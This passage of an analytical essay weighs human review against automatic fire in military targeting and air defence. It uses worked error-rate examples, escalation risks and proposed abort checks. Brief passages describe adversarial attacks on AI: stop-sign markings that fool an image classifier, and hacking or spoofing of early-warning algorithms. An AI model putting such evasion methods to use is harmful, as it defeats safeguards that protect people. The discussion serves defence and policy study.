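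The harm from each kind of error is the hardest figure to supply, and people will disagree about it, but a rough estimate is often enough. When most traffic is friendly, someone who prefers automatic fire must believe that letting one threat through is worse than shooting down 142 friendly aircraft. That could be true if the threat is a nuclear missile heading for a city, but hardly if it is a small drone heading for an empty runway.

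*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study of misses and false alarms that favoured machines for handling time-critical failures and people for most others. The example only partly supports this. Suppose the delay let half of all hostile tracks through instead of 2%. With 5 hostile and 95 friendly tracks, review would add 2.5 misses but prevent 14.25 false alarms, so it would still be the better choice unless a miss were more than 5.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. Time pressure is therefore a weaker reason for automatic fire when most tracks are friendly.

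Review can also add misses unrelated to delay. If reviewers wrongly dismiss another 3% of hostile tracks, the added misses in the mostly hostile traffic rise from 1.9 to 4.75, and review is the better choice only if a false alarm is more than 6.3 times as harmful as a miss. People often reject sound advice from a machine, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* also reports.

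A related formula comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They calculate the expected loss per decision as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

which is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, times the average severity of the harm. They argue that organisations spend too much on making models more accurate and too little on stopping wrong outputs from taking effect. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 before staff halted its faulty software. They calculate that better oversight would have cut the loss by 83%, but they assumed the effect of the oversight, so the figure is only an illustration.

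The formula also counts only the harm done by acting on wrong outputs. That suits a planned strike on a building, where holding fire usually does no immediate damage, but a ship's crew that wrongly holds fire during an attack may lose the ship. Air defence therefore needs a rule that also counts the harm from wrongly holding fire.

### Errors that the reviewer shares

Suppose 1,000 target records contain errors, and the machine misses 100 of them. If a reviewer also misses 10% of errors, but for unrelated reasons, 10 errors (1%) get past both. If both rely on the same faulty source, all 100 (10%) may get past.

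Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these figures. Suppose that 30 of the 100 errors come from a database that the reviewer also uses. He misses those 30 and 7 of the other 70, so 37 get through. Adding a second reviewer with the same database reduces that only to about 31, while giving the first reviewer an independent source for the 30 reduces it to about 10. At Minab, a link between the target database and the analyst's remark would probably have helped more than another approval.

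*Systems with Human Monitors* treats the person and the machine as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually set the machine's alarm threshold to suit the machine alone, but according to the paper's analysis, this is not the best setting for the pair. One reason is that reviewers, like the analysts who validate Maven's labels, seldom catch what the machine missed. A machine with a reviewer should therefore often report more of the doubtful objects than a machine that fires automatically, provided the reviewer has time to check them.

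### Time per case

The time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes, which is half an hour per case if there are 160 cases a day. If better fusion raises the number to 1,600, they have three minutes per case, and at 16,000 they have 18 seconds. The 5% in the example above might be realistic at half an hour per case but unrealistic at 18 seconds, so a commander who adds cases without adding reviewers should expect r to rise towards a.

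Long lists also leave less time to weigh the military gain against civilian harm. *Governing Acceleration* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) relays this criticism of Israel's targeting software. This weighing often comes last, when the least time remains.

An army can respond by hiring reviewers, limiting the number of cases, or letting software sort them. Suppose the software marks 100 of the 1,600 cases as doubtful. If the reviewers spend one minute on each of the other 1,500, they have 33 minutes for each doubtful one. This is a good use of their time if the software marks the cases it is likely to get wrong, but errors it makes with high confidence will get only a one-minute review. The reviewers can guard against this by fully checking 50 of the 1,500 cases, chosen at random. If the software were wrong on 5% of the 1,500, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error,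 and could then stop relying on the sorting.

### Costs the calculation leaves out

Somebody has to answer for a wrongful strike, but the person who approved it may have had little influence on it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a way to calculate a person's share of responsibility when a person and a machine classify objects together. The share depends on how sensitive each is, meaning how well each can tell targets from everything else. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share is below 20%. If both are highly and equally sensitive, it is between 40% and 60%.

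These figures measure influence, which is different from guilt. A commander who switches on a weapon he knows to be unreliable can be fully to blame for what it does, even if he had no influence on the individual shot. But the figures are a reason for investigators to look at decisions made before the final click, by the people who tested the machine and chose where to use it. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision support, that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units document the software's flaws and the users' mistakes. Such records would help investigators assign responsibility even for a shot that nobody reviewed.

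The example also treats the error rates as fixed, though an enemy can change them. An enemy who learns that the software spares anything flying slowly along an airway will fly drones that way. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that adversaries or third parties might hack early-warning algorithms or feed them false signals, and that engineers would have to train the algorithms on simulated data because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. A reviewer who has seen a trick once can warn colleagues within minutes, whereas fixed software will repeat the mistake until somebody changes it.

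Deception is not always a reason for review. An enemy who adds 300 cheap decoys to 100 tracks cuts the time reviewers have for each track to a quarter. If the system fires automatically, the same decoys could use up 300 interceptors. Which is worse depends on whether the defenders are shorter of time or interceptors.

How easily people can undo an action also matters, because it affects how much harm each error does. Srivastava and Sah expect extra automation to raise losses more steeply where failures are irreversible. An armed force can therefore divide an action into steps and automate those it can reverse. On a ship, software could turn a radar, sound the alarm and prepare an interceptor, while an officer decides whether to launch. If preparation takes 20 seconds, the officer can spend 15 of them reviewing the track without delaying the launch. But he must know exactly which step is his,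 as the loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq may have shown.

A mistake that people discover too late is also hard to reverse. Srivastava and Sah score automation by who makes the decision, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure, then take the highest of the three scores. By that measure, a strike that an officer approves still counts as highly automated if nobody would notice a wrong target until after the explosion.

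### Escalation between automated forces

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, points out that an opponent may mistake a military error for a deliberate act. If both sides respond automatically, one false alarm can provoke a real attack, which the first side's system would then correctly detect and answer. The rule above can mislead here. Once real missiles are on their way, most tracks are hostile and automatic fire looks like the right choice, even though it would have been unnecessary without the original error.

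RAND, an American research institute, played out such a conflict in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. According to the report, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. One exploratory game is enough to show that unintended escalation can happen, but not to estimate how often it would.

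*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says past crises were managed partly because decisions took hours rather than seconds and because governments had built up communication channels over decades. It adds that AI could partly offset the danger by improving early warning and crisis management. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more optimistic, arguing that human decisions remain central to managing crises and that ignorance of an enemy's algorithms makes escalation more likely only once the two sides are already fighting.

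Some governments may want less human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have gained credibility because people had less control over them. A leader who thinks this way would see the greater danger of a false alarm as part of the threat, which is a good reason not to let one side weigh the risks alone.

The risk of escalation is not always a reason to require human review. Automatic defence against missiles and drones may calm a conflict, because a government that loses a ship and its crew has more reason to retaliate than one whose automatic guns destroyed the incoming missile. Automatic retaliation against the launch site, however, could widen the conflict.

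### If an opponent automates

Suppose one side's drones select and attack targets within two seconds, while the other side's wait ten seconds for approval. The slower drones may be destroyed while they wait. This gives their owner a strong reason to automate too, even if both sides would be safer if neither did. In the example, a faster opponent increases the share of hostile tracks that get through during the delay. If that share rose from 2% to 40%, reviewing the mostly hostile traffic would add 38 misses and prevent 0.75 false alarms. Review would be worthwhile only if a false alarm did over 50 times as much harm as a miss.

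Hegseth made a broader argument based on speed in his January 2026 AI strategy. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that he wrote that military AI will be a race and therefore "speed wins". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that he also asked commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

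These passages are mostly about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly a weapon fires. An army can introduce new software every month and still have people approve every strike. But hasty adoption does affect the choice between review and automatic action. The strategy created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law that slows AI down, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as calling barriers in testing and evaluation "operational risks". Some of those barriers may be pointless paperwork, but commanders need testing to learn the error rates in the decision rule. Without it, they can't know whether a system hits 2% or 20% of friendly tracks.

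*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but warns that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Scharre (2026), of the Washington think tank CNAS, thinks the Pentagon is right to focus on speed, but that its methods for making sure AI works will have to catch up. The two views are compatible, provided testing speeds up instead of being skipped.

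The argument that an opponent's fast weapons leave no choice but to automate applies only where delay causes misses. Even if an enemy can select buildings to bomb in seconds, his own headquarters stays in place, and a planner who wants to strike it can still take a day. The right response to his faster targeting may be to disperse, hide or shoot down what he sends. Fast automation can also hurt the side that uses it, since a force that fires at a fifth of its own aircraft will soon lose some of them.

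Horowitz adds that militaries want systems that work, and that leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. He finds this argument less persuasive for states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack, since they might respond to faster conventional warfare by giving commanders advance authority to launch. The argument is also weaker for cheap drones, because an army that loses a hundred of them to a software fault can keep fighting.

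In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre said it might be several decades before war moves too fast for people to control, except in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. He thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and proposes "circuit breakers" instead, a term stock exchanges use for rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. A military version could stop a cyber attack that spreads beyond its intended network. It would be dangerous in a ship's last defence, because an enemy who learned that the guns stop after 20 shots would send 21 missiles.

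Rivals can also work together to reduce the danger. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about their deployment of autonomous systems. A government that knows how a rival's drones behave may be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack, though the agreement wouldn't slow any weapon down. The speed argument is strongest for defence against fast weapons, and an opponent's automation gives little reason to automate much beyond that.

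### Mixed arrangements

An armed force can automate fusion and still have a person review the action. If matching reports by hand takes 25 minutes of a 30-minute case and software does it in one, the reviewer gains 24 minutes to check the software's matches. He loses that time if his superiors then give him six times as many cases. The force therefore has to limit the number of cases when it introduces the software, before anyone gets used to the higher output.

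Commanders can also limit automatic defence by place and time. Suppose the two kinds of traffic in the example share one sky: the mostly hostile tracks come through a narrow sector facing the enemy's coast, and the mostly friendly ones are everywhere else. For all 200 tracks, the averages are:

| Arrangement | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire everywhere | 20 | 0 |
| Review everywhere | 5 | 2 |
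| Automatic fire in the sector, review elsewhere | 5.75 | 0.1 |

The mixed arrangement comes close to the best figure in each column, but it depends on the boundary. If 20 friendly aircraft return through the sector, it contains 95 hostile and 25 friendly tracks, and review there is already worthwhile if a false alarm is more than half as bad as a miss. Permission to fire automatically should therefore expire after a set time, so that somebody has to check the flight plans before renewing it. Such limits fit American policy, which already treats supervised defence against fast attacks as a special case. They also fit the view of Wood and colleagues that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself.

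An automatic check can be allowed to stop a strike but not to order one. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building such a check into the weapon. People would choose the target, and the weapon would abort the attack and record the reason if its sensors unexpectedly found a red cross, another protected object or a signal of surrender. They contrast this with more ambitious designs in which software judges everything the laws of war permit, including whether civilian harm is proportionate. A short list of prohibitions needs much less interpretation, and the software cannot start an attack that nobody ordered.

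An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition depot. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, a breach of the laws of war, and that checking the site against the Red Cross's own information could expose the trick. The weapon would also react only to protected objects that the planners had not expected, so staff who already knew about the trick could still order the strike.

Subtler markings might fool the software itself. In one experiment, researchers added marks that looked like wear and tear to stop signs, and an image classifier mistook all of them for 45 mph speed signs. Another team found that a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, recognised every one. Galliott and Scholz think the original result depended on perfectly cropped pictures, but they accept that the question needs more research.

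A missile's sensor may detect the target only in the last seconds, and an aborted missile will still land somewhere. Most schools carry no protective emblem, so Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of schools and hospitals into weapons. That could have stopped the strike at Minab, but only if the locations had come from a source other than the faulty database.

Such a check suits attacks on fixed targets, where a mistaken halt usually delays the attack by a day. It is riskier on a defensive weapon. If it wrongly stopped 2% of shots at incoming missiles, it would add as many misses as the delay for human review did in the example.
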